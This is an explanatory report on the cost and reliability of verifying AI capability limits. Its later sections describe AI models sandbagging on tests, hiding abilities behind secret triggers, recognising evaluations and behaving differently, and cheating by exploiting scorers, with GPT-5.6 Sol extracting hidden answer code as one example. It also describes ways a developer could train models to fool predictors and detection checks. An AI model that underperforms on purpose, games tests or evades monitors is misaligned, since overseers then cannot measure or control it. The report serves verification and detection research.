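A Verifier could use successive halving to look for the best harness, though the method doesn't determine whether a model is under a limit. Starting with 16 harnesses, the program could make five practice attempts with each, then ten more with each of the best eight, 20 more with each of the best four and 40 more with each of the best two. This takes 320 attempts, compared with 1,200 if every harness got the 75 attempts that the finalists receive. The winner will probably have been a little lucky, so the official score should come from fresh tasks.

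### A Prover who knows the method

The reported error rates come from models whose developers weren't trying to defeat these methods. Song and colleagues warn that errors may grow when a new model differs from those used to build the predictor. A Prover can create such a difference on purpose.

PACE would be especially easy to exploit. It predicts a model's SWE-bench Verified score from 100 selected questions, 65 of which test image understanding, although the repair tasks involve only text. Song and colleagues explain that those questions separate the leading models well. Because the connection is only statistical, a Prover could get a low predicted score by training its model to do badly on visual puzzles while leaving its programming skill intact. A Prover that can read the formula would also know which questions affect the prediction most.

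EarlyEval has a similar weakness. Its classifiers rely on signs such as repeated actions and long stretches without a change to the code. A Prover could train a model to begin every task by appearing stuck, so that the program stops the run and records a failure before the model does any real work.

In an adaptive test, a model that deliberately fails the first few tasks may receive easier ones and never face those that would reveal its ability. A harness supplied by the Prover that performs well only with a large budget could lose the early rounds of successive halving. Wald's test is harder to manipulate because it uses results from the real tasks, but the program must run those tasks in a random order that the Prover can't predict. The test is also short, so a cheating model may have to fail only 25 tasks.

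The Verifier can protect itself by finishing a random sample of the work that the shortcut would skip. Suppose EarlyEval stops 500 of 1,000 attempts as failures. The program could let a random 60 of those run to the end. If none succeeds, probably no more than 5% of the 500 would have succeeded, so stopping them lowered the score by at most about 2.5 points.

If a predictor like PACE predicts a low score for a model, the program could run the model on 30 randomly chosen cyber tasks and require the full test if it solves more than two. This rule would send a model with a true solve rate of 20% to the full test about 96% of the time. It would also send a model with a true rate of 5% to the full test about 19% of the time, but that would waste only compute.

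These checks work only if the model makes an honest attempt at the real tasks. They can't expose a model that deliberately fails both those tasks and the questions used to predict its results on them. The safest use of a predictor is to decide which models get the full test first, without clearing any model on the prediction alone.

### Faults that every run repeats

None of the formulas accounts for mistakes in the tasks themselves. If the answer key is wrong, a model that gives the correct answer fails every attempt, and more repeats narrow the margin of error around a wrong score.

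In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full set, so a perfect programmer might score no more than about 84%. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which can raise scores. Epoch AI's June 2026 revision of FrontierMath addressed errors in 42% of its problems.

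Faulty tasks could easily cause a false pass under the cyber rule. Suppose 20 of the 200 tasks are impossible because the secret string is missing. A model that solves 22% of the other 180 would score 19.8% overall and appear to comply with the rule.

Faults that make a task too easy have the opposite effect. Kapoor and colleagues found that some agents looked up a benchmark's answers online instead of solving the tasks. They also had to discard the results from one harness because it had leaked test data, which they discovered only after paying for the runs. In both cases, the scores looked normal, and an automated analysis of the logs revealed the problem.

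Zero Energy contained a fault of this kind. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a misconfigured router let the models fake connections from inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The models still had to do much difficult work, but all 23 successes took place on a network that was easier to attack than its designers intended. A hundred more runs on that network would have given the models the same advantage.

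A task can also work correctly but measure the wrong thing. AISI built Cooling Tower to test attacks on operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office-computer sections, so its failure was weak evidence about its skill with industrial controls.

The states can find many faults before the test by running a known solution to every task and confirming that the scoring program accepts it. Srivastava has done this for 40 tasks, or 54 with an extension, out of more than 1,000 descriptions, which suggests how much work it takes. The program should also run an agent that does nothing, to check that it scores zero. After the test, inspectors can look first at tasks that no model has solved and at hard tasks that a weak model solved.

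The Verifier wants to keep the tasks secret, which makes this harder because the Prover can't check them in advance. The states could let the Prover challenge individual tasks after the run and have a neutral expert decide whether to remove them. They would have to agree on the grounds for removal beforehand, or the Prover would challenge every task that its model solved. If ten of the 200 tasks remain in dispute, the score is uncertain by up to five percentage points, however many times the model attempts each task.

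## Counting the compute, money and hours

More tasks, more repeats and longer runs all make a verdict more reliable, and all of them add to the bill. The cost of running a model on a test is

tasks × repeats × tokens per run × price per token

The same formula gives the compute if the last factor is FLOP per token instead of price.

Suppose the two states have studied how older models' scores rise with the token limit, and settled on ten attempts at each of the 200 cyber tasks, with a limit of two million tokens per run. The limit covers both what the model reads and what it writes. That makes 2,000 runs and at most four billion tokens.

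AI companies charge less for the tokens a model reads (input) than for those it writes (output). The example assumes that 97% of the tokens are input, at $4 per million, and that output costs $20 per million. The $4 is the standard input price for Claude Opus 5.5, since Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens of stored input, which is 5% of the standard price. The $20 assumes that output costs five times as much as input, as it does for the slightly older Claude Opus 5, which Artificial Analysis (2026) lists at $5 for input and $25 for output.

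| | Input | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per run | 1.94 million | 60,000 | 2 million |
| Cost per run | $7.76 | $1.20 | $8.96 |
| Cost of 2,000 runs | $15,520 | $2,400 | $17,920 |

The whole test therefore costs about $18,000, or $9 a run. If the model uses 100 billion parameters per token, the test takes about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, which is less than two millionths of a 5 × 10^26 FLOP training run. One chip that sustains 10^14 FLOP per second would take about 2,200 hours, so 100 such chips would finish in under a day.

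Ruling out a success rate above 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 runs. At the same length and price, these would cost about $270,000 and use 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP. Both figures are 15 times those for the 2,000 runs, but the compute is still only about 1/40,000 of that used in training.

### Why agents read far more than they write

A model keeps no memory between steps, so the harness sends it the whole record of the run each time it chooses a command. Suppose every step adds 2,500 tokens to the record, 1,500 from the model and 1,000 from the target computer. Over 40 steps, the model reads 2,500 × (1 + 2 + … + 39) tokens, or about 1.95 million, and writes 60,000.

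The number of tokens read grows with the square of the number of steps. An 80-step run would require reading 7.9 million tokens and cost about $34 instead of $9. Compaction can slow this growth by shortening the record.

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, found the same pattern in real runs. They ran eight models four times on each of the 500 software repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified. A repair took about 1,200 times as many tokens as a chat about code, mainly because the agents kept rereading their records.

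Companies avoid most of the repeated work by caching, or storing the results of processing a text so the model can reuse them at the next step. In the 40-step run, only about 5% of the input is new. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to store new text for five minutes. If the rest of the input comes from the cache at 5% of the normal price, the run costs about $2.05 and the whole test about $4,100. The compute falls to about 6 × 10^19 FLOP. This estimate uses the rule of thumb of two FLOP per parameter, which leaves out the work of relating each new token to a long record.

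Rereading still costs money when the input is cached. When Bai and colleagues broke down the bill for Claude Sonnet 4.5, cached input was the largest item in every phase, even though one output token cost roughly 80 times as much as one cached token. Slow commands also add to the cost. A password-cracking program that runs for ten minutes outlasts the five-minute cache, so the tester has to pay twice the input price for a cache that lasts an hour.

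Removing tool output from an agent's record to save money can raise the cost instead. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment that removed 38.4% of the tokens that tools had returned to an agent. The cost rose by 6.8% because the agent took extra steps to look for the missing material.

### Which assumption matters most

The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others as they were.

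| Change | Cost of the 2,000-run test |
|---|---|
| No change | $17,900 |
| 90% of tokens are input, instead of 97% | $22,400 |
| 95% of input comes from the cache | $4,100 |
| Five attempts per task, instead of ten | $9,000 |
| 32 million tokens per run | $287,000 |
| 50 million tokens per run | $448,000 |
| $15 for input and $75 for output | $67,200 |
| $0.10 for input and $0.40 for output | $440 |

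The last two rows use the September 2025 prices of Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, as listed by Kapoor and colleagues. Price has the widest range, but the parties know which model they are testing and can look up its price. Of the factors they must choose or estimate, tokens per run matters most. The invented model's score kept rising until 32 million tokens, and a test at that limit would cost 16 times as much as one at two million.

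The formula gives an upper bound on cost if we assume every run uses its full token allowance at full price. At the example's prices, a run of 50 million tokens would cost $224, but AISI's cyber runs with that limit averaged around $10. Caching and runs that ended early probably explain much of the difference.

The FLOP estimate depends just as strongly on the number of parameters the model uses per token, which companies often keep secret. If the model used a trillion parameters per token instead of 100 billion, the test would take 8 × 10^21 FLOP. The dollar figures include the company's profit, so a Prover that runs the test on its own chips may pay less, though secure hardware can add overhead.

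### What real evaluations have cost

Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on their 21,730 runs, or $1.84 each. One evaluation cost an average of $13 on the cheapest of their nine benchmarks, a set of data analysis tasks, and over $450 on the most expensive, Online Mind2Web, where agents operate websites. They didn't run Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they expected it to cost about $20,000.

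On Online Mind2Web, running GPT-5 in one harness cost $171 and running Claude Sonnet 4 in another cost $1,577, but their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. Both the model and the harness differed between those runs. A study cited in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* found that even with the same model, the cost of completing a piece of software varied about 2.5-fold between harnesses.

More recent prices come from the OpenHands Index, a public leaderboard that runs models in an open-source harness. In June 2026, Shi and colleagues collected its figures for three models, which they list as Claude 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table gives the range of prices across the three models for a single attempt at every task.

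| Test | Tasks | Cost of one pass | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 500 | $715 to $935 | $1.43 to $1.87 |
| SWT-bench (writing tests for software) | 500 | $460 to $810 | $0.92 to $1.62 |
| GAIA (general assistants) | 165 | $122 to $1,305 | $0.74 to $7.91 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal (repairs with images) | 517 | $641 to $2,270 | $1.24 to $4.39 |
| Commit0 (writing whole code libraries) | 54 | $64 to $674 | $1.19 to $12.48 |

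The example's $9 a run is near the top of this range, and its $2.05 with caching is in the middle. The cheapest model varied by benchmark. Gemini 3.1 Pro cost the most of the three on SWE-bench Verified and the least on Commit0.

Short tasks cost far less. In *DecisionBench*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.7 on tasks such as answering a customer under a company's rules. The cost was about 6 cents per task for a group of tasks that took little more than one step on average, and 26 cents for a group that took about eight.

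Tests of AI research are at the expensive end. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) puts the cost of a run at about $123 for RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, and about $466 for PaperBench, in which agents reproduce published research. At that rate, 2,000 PaperBench runs would cost about $932,000.

An agent's experiments during such a test also need compute. RE-Bench requires 640 gigabytes of graphics memory, the amount on eight large AI chips. If each of 2,000 runs occupied eight chips for eight hours, the experiments would take 128,000 chip-hours, compared with 2,200 for running the model in the cyber test. A rule about a model's ability to do AI research would therefore be much more expensive to check than the cyber rule.

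### Forecasting the bill

The parties need to estimate how much compute the evaluation will use before they reserve a data center. Expert ratings of task difficulty don't help much. Bai and colleagues found only a modest link between how long experts thought a repair would take a programmer and how many tokens agents used. About 7% of the tasks that experts rated at under 15 minutes took more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour.

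Asking the model doesn't work well either. Bai and colleagues had each agent inspect a task and predict how many tokens it would use. The correlation between predicted and actual use was at most 0.39, and every model underestimated its use. Two of the older models spent more than twice as much on the prediction as on the task.

A trial run is more useful for estimating cost. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports that a single 11-cent run predicted what an agent would spend on the same task, with different instructions and reasoning settings, to within about 36%. Without any measurement, the typical error was 161%. For the cyber test, running each of the 200 tasks once would cost about $1,800 and give a reasonable basis for budgeting the other 1,800 runs.

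Individual runs would still vary in cost. Bai and colleagues ran each task four times, and on average the most expensive run cost about twice as much as the cheapest. In extreme cases, one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. This variation has little effect on the total. If the costs of single runs had a standard deviation as large as their average, the total for 2,000 independent runs would typically be off by only about 2%. An error in the estimated average is much more serious, because it throws the total off by the same percentage.

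A compliant model may be more expensive to test than a dangerous one. Bai and colleagues found that models generally used more tokens on repair tasks that none of them could solve than on those that all of them could. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 but about two million for Kimi-K2. A model that complies with the cyber rule fails more than 80% of its runs, and many of those failed runs may continue until they reach the token limit.

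### Falling prices and rising frontier costs

The price of a given level of performance has fallen quickly. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combines token counts from Epoch AI's tests with archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025 to estimate how the cost of running a benchmark changed for models with the same score. Among the models that offered the best value, the cost fell by a factor of roughly five to ten a year. The paper attributes about a threefold yearly fall to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition.

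Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Newer models were often larger and reasoned at greater length. As Gundlach and colleagues illustrate, if the price of inference falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much inference, getting the best score costs ten times as much.

Under these trends, running the cyber test a year from now could cost $1,800 to $3,600 for a model of today's ability and $54,000 to $324,000 for the best model of that time. The Verifier will usually have to pay the higher amount, because the newest models are most likely to break the rule. Even if the cost rose 18-fold and the increase were all compute, the test would use only about 1/35,000 of the compute of a 5 × 10^26 FLOP training run.

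The estimates are rough. For a set of difficult science questions, the 90% confidence interval for the yearly price fall runs from 2.4-fold to 11.5-fold. For SWE-bench Verified, which has only 13 data points, the interval includes a price increase. The estimated rise in frontier costs is based on a handful of record-setting models. Gundlach and colleagues also left out the newer agent benchmarks with long records, which they say are becoming prohibitively expensive.

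Prices per token have kept falling. Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens in September 2025, and its successor, Claude Opus 4.5, cost $5, according to *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4. But a tester who uses the saving to raise the token limit, which the evidence on elicitation supports, may pay as much as before or more.

### Why hours may run out before compute

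Extra chips can't shorten a single run, because the model needs the result of one command before it can choose the next. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Claude Opus 5 outputs 52.8 tokens per second, close to the 50 assumed earlier, and that its fast mode is about 2.5 times as fast. Fast mode would cut the time for a million output tokens from 5.6 hours to a little over two.

The runs in the cyber test are short by comparison. Writing 60,000 tokens takes 20 minutes, and if each of the 40 commands takes 30 seconds to finish, the run lasts 40 minutes. Doing 2,000 runs one after another would take 56 days. Doing 100 at a time would take about 13 hours, but the tester would need 100 separate copies of the target network. Kapoor and colleagues cut an evaluation from weeks to hours by using hundreds of virtual machines in parallel.

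Running attempts in parallel doesn't shorten any single attempt. Adamczewski and Bloom allowed up to 72 hours for each attempt at an open mathematical conjecture. A Verifier with a week in a shared data center could fit in two rounds of such attempts, so if it found a fault after the first round, rerunning the attempts would use up the second. Garikaparthi and colleagues list 8 to 32 hours for RE-Bench and 12 to 24 for their own research tasks. On their tasks, an agent running on GPT-5 stopped improving after about nine hours, which the tester could learn only by letting it continue. A faster model would help only partly, because the agent also has to wait for its experiments to finish.

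Methods that save compute can take longer. Wald's sequential test needs 72 runs on average to clear a model that solves 10% of tasks. At 40 minutes each, those runs take two days if the program waits for each result before starting the next task. The fixed-length test needs 133 runs, but they could all take place at once and finish in 40 minutes. Running the sequential test in batches of 20 would keep much of the saving in compute and finish in a few hours.

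The work around the runs often takes longer than the runs themselves. METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, makes six runs on each task, or about 1,000 per model. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these runs should take about a day in theory, but the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks. Staff have to set up access to the model, use practice tasks to choose a harness, restart runs when the equipment breaks, and repair faulty tasks. Several people then review the runs in which the model may have cheated.

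### The work outside the runs

Writing good tasks takes a lot of skilled labor. To build ResearchGym, Garikaparthi and colleagues began with 1,387 research papers. An AI model and a set of filters reduced these to 90, and people selected five. For each of the five, the team removed the paper's new method from its code, checked that no hint of it remained, and put the method back to confirm that the scoring program reproduced the published results. The team found that scoring tasks reliably was the main bottleneck in adding more.

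Tasks also need maintenance. In version 1.1, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 by adding 73 and removing 15. It also updated 53, so about 40% of the original tasks had to be changed or removed. Some had confusing instructions or scoring errors, and others were easy to cheat on.

Measuring how hard a task is requires timing people as they do it. METR hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, and it bases the time for most tasks on their successful attempts. This becomes expensive for long tasks. If three people each spend 40 hours on a task at $100 an hour, one measurement costs $12,000, and more if any of them fail. METR's version 1.1 has 31 tasks that METR expects to take people at least eight hours, but it had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the other 26.

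The states need to know how long the tasks take people to judge whether they require an expert, and so whether 20% is a sensible limit, though the score under the cyber rule doesn't depend on these times. A comparison with an older model doesn't require them either, but older models may become unavailable. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 earlier models for version 1.1, partly because some were no longer public.

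Reading the transcripts is also expensive. A person would need about five hours to read a 40-step run, even without the repeated input, and 10,000 hours to read all 2,000 runs. An AI inspector could read them all once for about $800 in input tokens, and people would then need to read only the runs it flags.

Some of those runs will point to faults in the test. On three of their benchmarks, Kapoor and colleagues found that agents had hit an obstacle, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% of failed tasks. The invented model fails about 1,650 of its 2,000 runs, so at that rate about 660 would need checking. Repeating all 660 would cost only about $5,900, but someone would first have to find and fix the faults.

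A rough budget for the cyber test shows how these costs compare. The hours and the $100 hourly rate for skilled work are both assumptions.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Scored runs | 2,000 runs at $9 | $18,000 |
| Choosing a harness | 320 practice runs at $9 | $2,900 |
| Writing and checking tasks | 200 tasks, 20 hours each | $400,000 |
| Measuring human times | 200 tasks, three people, five hours each | $300,000 |
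| Reading flagged transcripts | 100 transcripts, five hours each | $50,000 |
| Repairing the harness and tasks | Two engineers for two weeks | $16,000 |

The model runs account for less than 3% of the roughly $787,000 total. Even if the human work took only a tenth of the assumed hours, it would cost more than three times as much as the runs. Compute becomes a major expense only with much longer runs or many more of them, as in the 30,000-run test.

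The states can spread the $700,000 for tasks and human times over several models, depending on how often they test. If they use the same tasks for ten models, each model's share is $70,000. But tasks lose their value once a Prover has seen them or most new models can solve them. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the suite METR enlarged in January as already nearly saturated, and measuring stronger models would require still longer tasks.

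## Detecting underperformance and cheating

The budget for the cyber test is enough to produce a precise score, but that score can still be wrong. The model may deliberately perform below its ability, either on its own or because its developer trained it to, which researchers call sandbagging. It may recognize a test and behave differently than it would with an ordinary user. It may also exploit a weakness in the scoring program to get credit for a task it didn't do. The harness can run normally and report a plausible score in all of these cases.

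Sandbagging lowers the score, so under the cyber rule it can cause a false pass. Exploiting the scorer can cause an error in either direction. The program may flag a model that complies with the rule if it counts a cheating run as a success, or clear a model that could have solved the task honestly if it counts the run as a failure.

### Models that notice the test

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI measured evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. The rate rose from 2% to 20.6% over an experimental training run. A model that recognizes a test has the information it needs to change its behavior, but it doesn't necessarily do so. It may also recognize the test without mentioning it, which would make any count based on its written reasoning too low.

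Verification makes tests easy to recognize. Under the cyber rule, every model does tasks in the same format on sealed-off computers, and a dishonest Prover could train its model to look for those signs. The Verifier can make the tasks look more like ordinary work, but that takes more skilled labor, which already takes up most of the budget.

### Three scores from the same runs

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same harness. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

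METR tried to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes in half of its attempts. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
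| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that the lowest figure puts the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The 270-hour figure is equivalent to nearly seven working weeks. Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, so it was not a neutral compromise.

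METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, relying on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. A Verifier could hardly rely on figures supplied by a rival state to settle a dispute with it.

The same problem could change a verdict under the cyber rule. Suppose a model honestly solves its task in 340 of the 2,000 runs and cheats in another 200. Its score is 17% if the program counts the cheating runs as failures, 18.9% if it discards them and 27% if it counts them as successes. The program should print "inconclusive" when the verdict depends on that choice. Repeating the 200 runs would cost little, but engineers would first have to close the loophole, and the model might find another. Clearer instructions may help, since METR believes the wording of a task affects how often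 models cheat.

In a hacking test, a model may cheat by breaking into the computer that scores it. Because the break-in is itself hacking, the states should decide in advance whether it counts as evidence of the ability they want to limit.

### What a dishonest Prover could submit

Users often discover new abilities in a model for months after its release, so Harack and colleagues treat any test score as a lower bound on ability. A Prover that wants to deceive the Verifier can deliberately widen the gap between a model's score and its ability. It could submit a model whose forbidden ability stays locked until the model receives a secret signal. It could build a powerful system out of smaller models that each look harmless in a test. It could also use an existing model to write training data for a new one, a technique called distillation, making the new model more capable than the Verifier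 would expect from its declared data and compute.

Harack and colleagues offer only partial remedies. Strict declarations of each model's training data and intended use would help expose a system assembled from parts, because a mismatch between the two would be suspicious. They think tracing where all the training data came from is probably infeasible, so the rules should assume that developers use distillation. To detect a locked ability, the Verifier could train small models with the Prover's algorithm on known data, use them to estimate how well a full-sized model should perform, and investigate a submitted model that falls well short. The states could also require all models to be smaller than the smallest that could plausibly be dangerous. This would remove the need to find the hidden ability but would also rule out many harmless models.

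Harack and colleagues expected that a Prover would most likely need a secret advance in algorithms to carry out this kind of deception. Later experiments suggest that hiding an existing ability takes much less, since research teams did it with ordinary fine-tuning.

### A blind trial

The best evidence on detection comes from *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study by AISI, the research organization FAR.AI and Anthropic. It describes a contest between two teams. One team prepared five models, two of which hid abilities on certain tests. The other three were honest, though two of them had odd but harmless habits that might look suspicious. The second team had to find the sandbagging models without knowing how many there were or how they had been trained. It could compare each model only with a weaker one known to be honest.

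The teams played a practice round with simpler models and then a harder final round in two phases. The searching team could train the models only in the last phase.

| Phase | Working time | Sandbagging models caught | Honest models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice round | 40 person-hours | 1 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
| Final round, no training | 160 person-hours | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Final round, training allowed | 80 person-hours | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |

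Without training access, the team classified only one of the five models correctly, and it named one of the two sandbagging models as the only model fit to deploy. With training access, it identified that model as sandbagging but became less confident about the other, which it had correctly suspected. Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its confidence because the rules rewarded bold guesses. Five models are also far too few to estimate an error rate.

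Still, this much work would be too expensive for many official tests. The final round took 240 person-hours, or 48 per model. At the $100 hourly rate assumed for the cyber test, the labor would cost $4,800 per model, plus the cost of the runs.

Models that were not sandbagging caused much of the trouble. One was a copy of the comparison model, padded to look larger. The team expected a larger model to do better, so it put the chance that this one was sandbagging at 95%. The scaling check that Harack and colleagues propose could fail in a similar way, because a model may perform worse than expected because of poor training rather than deception.

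### Reading transcripts and asking questions

Transcript review, which needs only the model's outputs, exposed some obviously deliberate mistakes in the practice round. In the final round, the team found no examples of suspicious behavior from one of the sandbagging models. AI agents that read the transcripts were also too quick to suspect sandbagging. One of them took an honest model's score of almost exactly 50% as a possible sign that the model was controlling how often it failed.

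Cheating is easier to find this way than sandbagging, because a model has to do something unusual to exploit a scorer but can sandbag just by failing. An AI inspector would do better if it could read the model's private reasoning. OpenAI gave METR this access for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR approves of OpenAI not training its models on their private reasoning, because such training could teach them to conceal their intentions. If later models showed much less misbehavior, METR might become more worried, since the models might have learned to evade detection.

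Asking a model whether it sandbags works poorly. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked several models 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. Llama-3.3-70B, an ordinary model, falsely confessed on three of them, and a smaller model in the same family did so on six.

Changing the instructions was no more reliable in the blind trial. The team tried examples of solved tasks and 16 other prompts, looking for a sudden rise in a model's score. One rise of eight percentage points helped the team correctly flag a model that was hiding its hacking ability. But honest models often improved just as much, sometimes in response to text unrelated to the task.

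### Fine-tuning to recover hidden ability

Fine-tuning was the most successful method in the trial. In the final round, training on a single solution from the same test restored the full hidden ability of both sandbagging models. The team missed one of them only because it had no time to try fine-tuning on tasks that used tools. Taylor and colleagues later confirmed that fine-tuning would have raised that model's hacking score by about 35 percentage points.

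That figure would have exaggerated the deception, because unlocking the model with its secret signal raised the score by only 13 points. Training also raised the scores of some honest models by around ten points, so a rise doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. This matters less for the cyber rule, which limits what a model can do and doesn't require proof of intent, so the Verifier can use the score after training.

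The states would have to decide whether the same 20% limit should apply to that score. It should if criminals will be able to fine-tune the released model. Otherwise, the states could set a higher limit for the fine-tuned copy, so that an honest model doesn't fail because of what it learned during the test.

The demonstrations have to resemble the tested tasks. Training on reasoning and programming questions did not recover the hacking ability of the model that sandbagged only on hacking. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests also did not raise either sandbagging model's score.

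Hidden ability can survive some forms of training. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) studied reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts. If the model never makes a good attempt, there is nothing to reward. One model in the study passed about 65% of programming checks normally and about 20% when hiding its ability, and reinforcement learning did not close the gap. Fine-tuning on correct examples from a smaller model closed it in about 100 training steps, and ten steps were enough to recover hidden knowledge of biology.

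The examples in that programming experiment came from a weaker model, which is encouraging for a Verifier that has no trusted model as strong as the Prover's. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* reports that fine-tuning can reliably recover hidden ability when it is followed by or mixed with reinforcement learning, even if the supervisor can't fully check the answers. But MATS, the research program that supported the work, stresses that the model must not be able to tell training from deployment. If it can, it may perform well during training and go back to sandbagging afterwards.

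For the cyber test, the states might prepare 40 solved practice tasks, which would cost $80,000 at 20 hours each. A solved task contains about 100,000 tokens, so training on the full set ten times would process 40 million tokens. Training takes roughly six FLOP per parameter for each token, for a total of 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP, or 3% of the compute for the 2,000 scored runs. Running the test again on the trained copy would cost another $18,000.

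### Looking inside the model

Testers with access to a model's activations can use a probe, a small classifier that looks for patterns associated with deception. A probe adds little compute because it reads numbers the model already produces. In the blind trial, probes gave consistently high deception scores to the sandbagging model that had evaded every other method in the first phase. The team didn't trust the probes enough to act on this result. There was some reason for caution, since the probes also reacted to a harmless habit in one of the honest models and failed on the other sandbagging model.

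False alarms may be hard to remove. In *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*, Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) found that probes flagged 99% of examples from honest models that had only been fine-tuned. Almost every released model has had further training of some kind, so a probe with this fault would be useless to a Verifier.

A tester can also alter the model's internals. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) adjusted the activations of 11 models with hidden abilities and recovered 94% to 101% of the missing performance. The right adjustment depended on how the researchers had made each model underperform, which a Verifier wouldn't know for a rival's model.

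Another method adds random noise to the model's weights. Noise normally makes a model worse, but *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2025) proposes it as a way to disrupt sandbagging and reveal the hidden ability. The method exposed the sandbagging models that Jang and colleagues built. Results were much less clear in the AISI trial's follow-up work. The best score at any noise level averaged 9.4% above the starting score when models were sandbagging and 3.8% when they weren't, and the results varied too much to distinguish the two cases reliably.

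Adding noise is also expensive, because the tester has to repeat the test at many noise levels. Jang and colleagues used 31 levels with three random draws each, or 93 runs. Repeating the whole cyber test that many times would cost about $1.7 million, though a tester could run a tenth of the tasks for $170,000.

### Comparing behavior across tasks and settings

Some consistency checks need only the model's answers. If a model gets only 10 of 100 four-option questions right, it probably knows many of the answers and is avoiding them, since guessing would produce a score that low less than once in a thousand tries. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) traces this idea to clinical tests for patients who fake memory problems. It warns that a sophisticated model could imitate both the score and the answer pattern of an honest one.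 The check doesn't work on the cyber tasks, because guessing scores zero there and no score can be lower.

The tester can also give the same tasks twice and change only what the model believes about them. *Propensities Please* (2026) labels ordinary data-analysis questions as a test of dangerous ability and trains the model to believe the label. A drop in the score reveals a tendency to sandbag. For the cyber rule, the program could run the 200 tasks both with and without signs of an official test, which would double the cost of the runs. A model that recognizes the tasks themselves would fail both times, so the scores would match.

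Unseen tasks prevent a Prover from training its model to fail a known list, but a model can still learn to underperform on a kind of task. The sandbagging models in the blind trial had learned to do this, and they underperformed on the searching team's tests even though they had never trained on those tests.

Comparison with deployment avoids the need to make a test look real. Harack and colleagues suggest that the Prover commit to a record of a released model's actual work, and that the Verifier then choose a random sample to check. If one interaction in 1,000 showed the forbidden ability, a sample of 3,000 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. An AI inspector could read 3,000 records, each as long as a cyber run, for about $1,200. However, the evidence arrives only after release, and the Prover's customers would have to accept that a foreign inspector may read their work.

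The next table applies these checks to the cyber test. It leaves out the cost of building the secure site.

| Check | Access needed | Added cost | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on solved tasks | Permission to train a copy | $98,000 | About a day for the rerun, plus weeks to prepare solutions |
| Probes | Activations | Mostly staff time | Days to calibrate |
| Noise in the weights | Weights | $170,000 to $1.7 million | Days to weeks |
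| Same tasks with and without test signs | Outputs | $18,000 | About a day |
| New tasks | Outputs | $400,000 | Months of writing, done in advance |
| Sample of real use | Records from deployment | $1,200 for AI reading | Only after release |
| Transcript review | Transcripts, ideally with private reasoning | $800 for AI reading, $50,000 for human follow-up | One to two weeks |

The times are rough estimates that assume 100 parallel runs. The two cheapest checks that need only outputs are among the easiest for a capable sandbagger to defeat.

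### How much confidence a pass restores

A Prover that knows which checks the Verifier will use can run them on its own model, retrain the model whenever a check catches it, and submit the model only when it passes. Soopal and colleagues found that a check of written answers fell from almost perfect discrimination (0.978 on a scale where 0.5 is chance) to near chance (0.560) after the other side adapted to it. A detection rate measured on models that nobody had adapted to the check is therefore weak evidence of how well the check would work against a determined state.

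Adding more checks helps less than it seems to. Three checks that each miss 30% of violations would together miss only 2.7% if their mistakes were independent, but the mistakes wouldn't be independent if the Prover had rehearsed all three checks. The Verifier could keep some checks secret, but then the Prover would have to let code it hadn't read run on its model.

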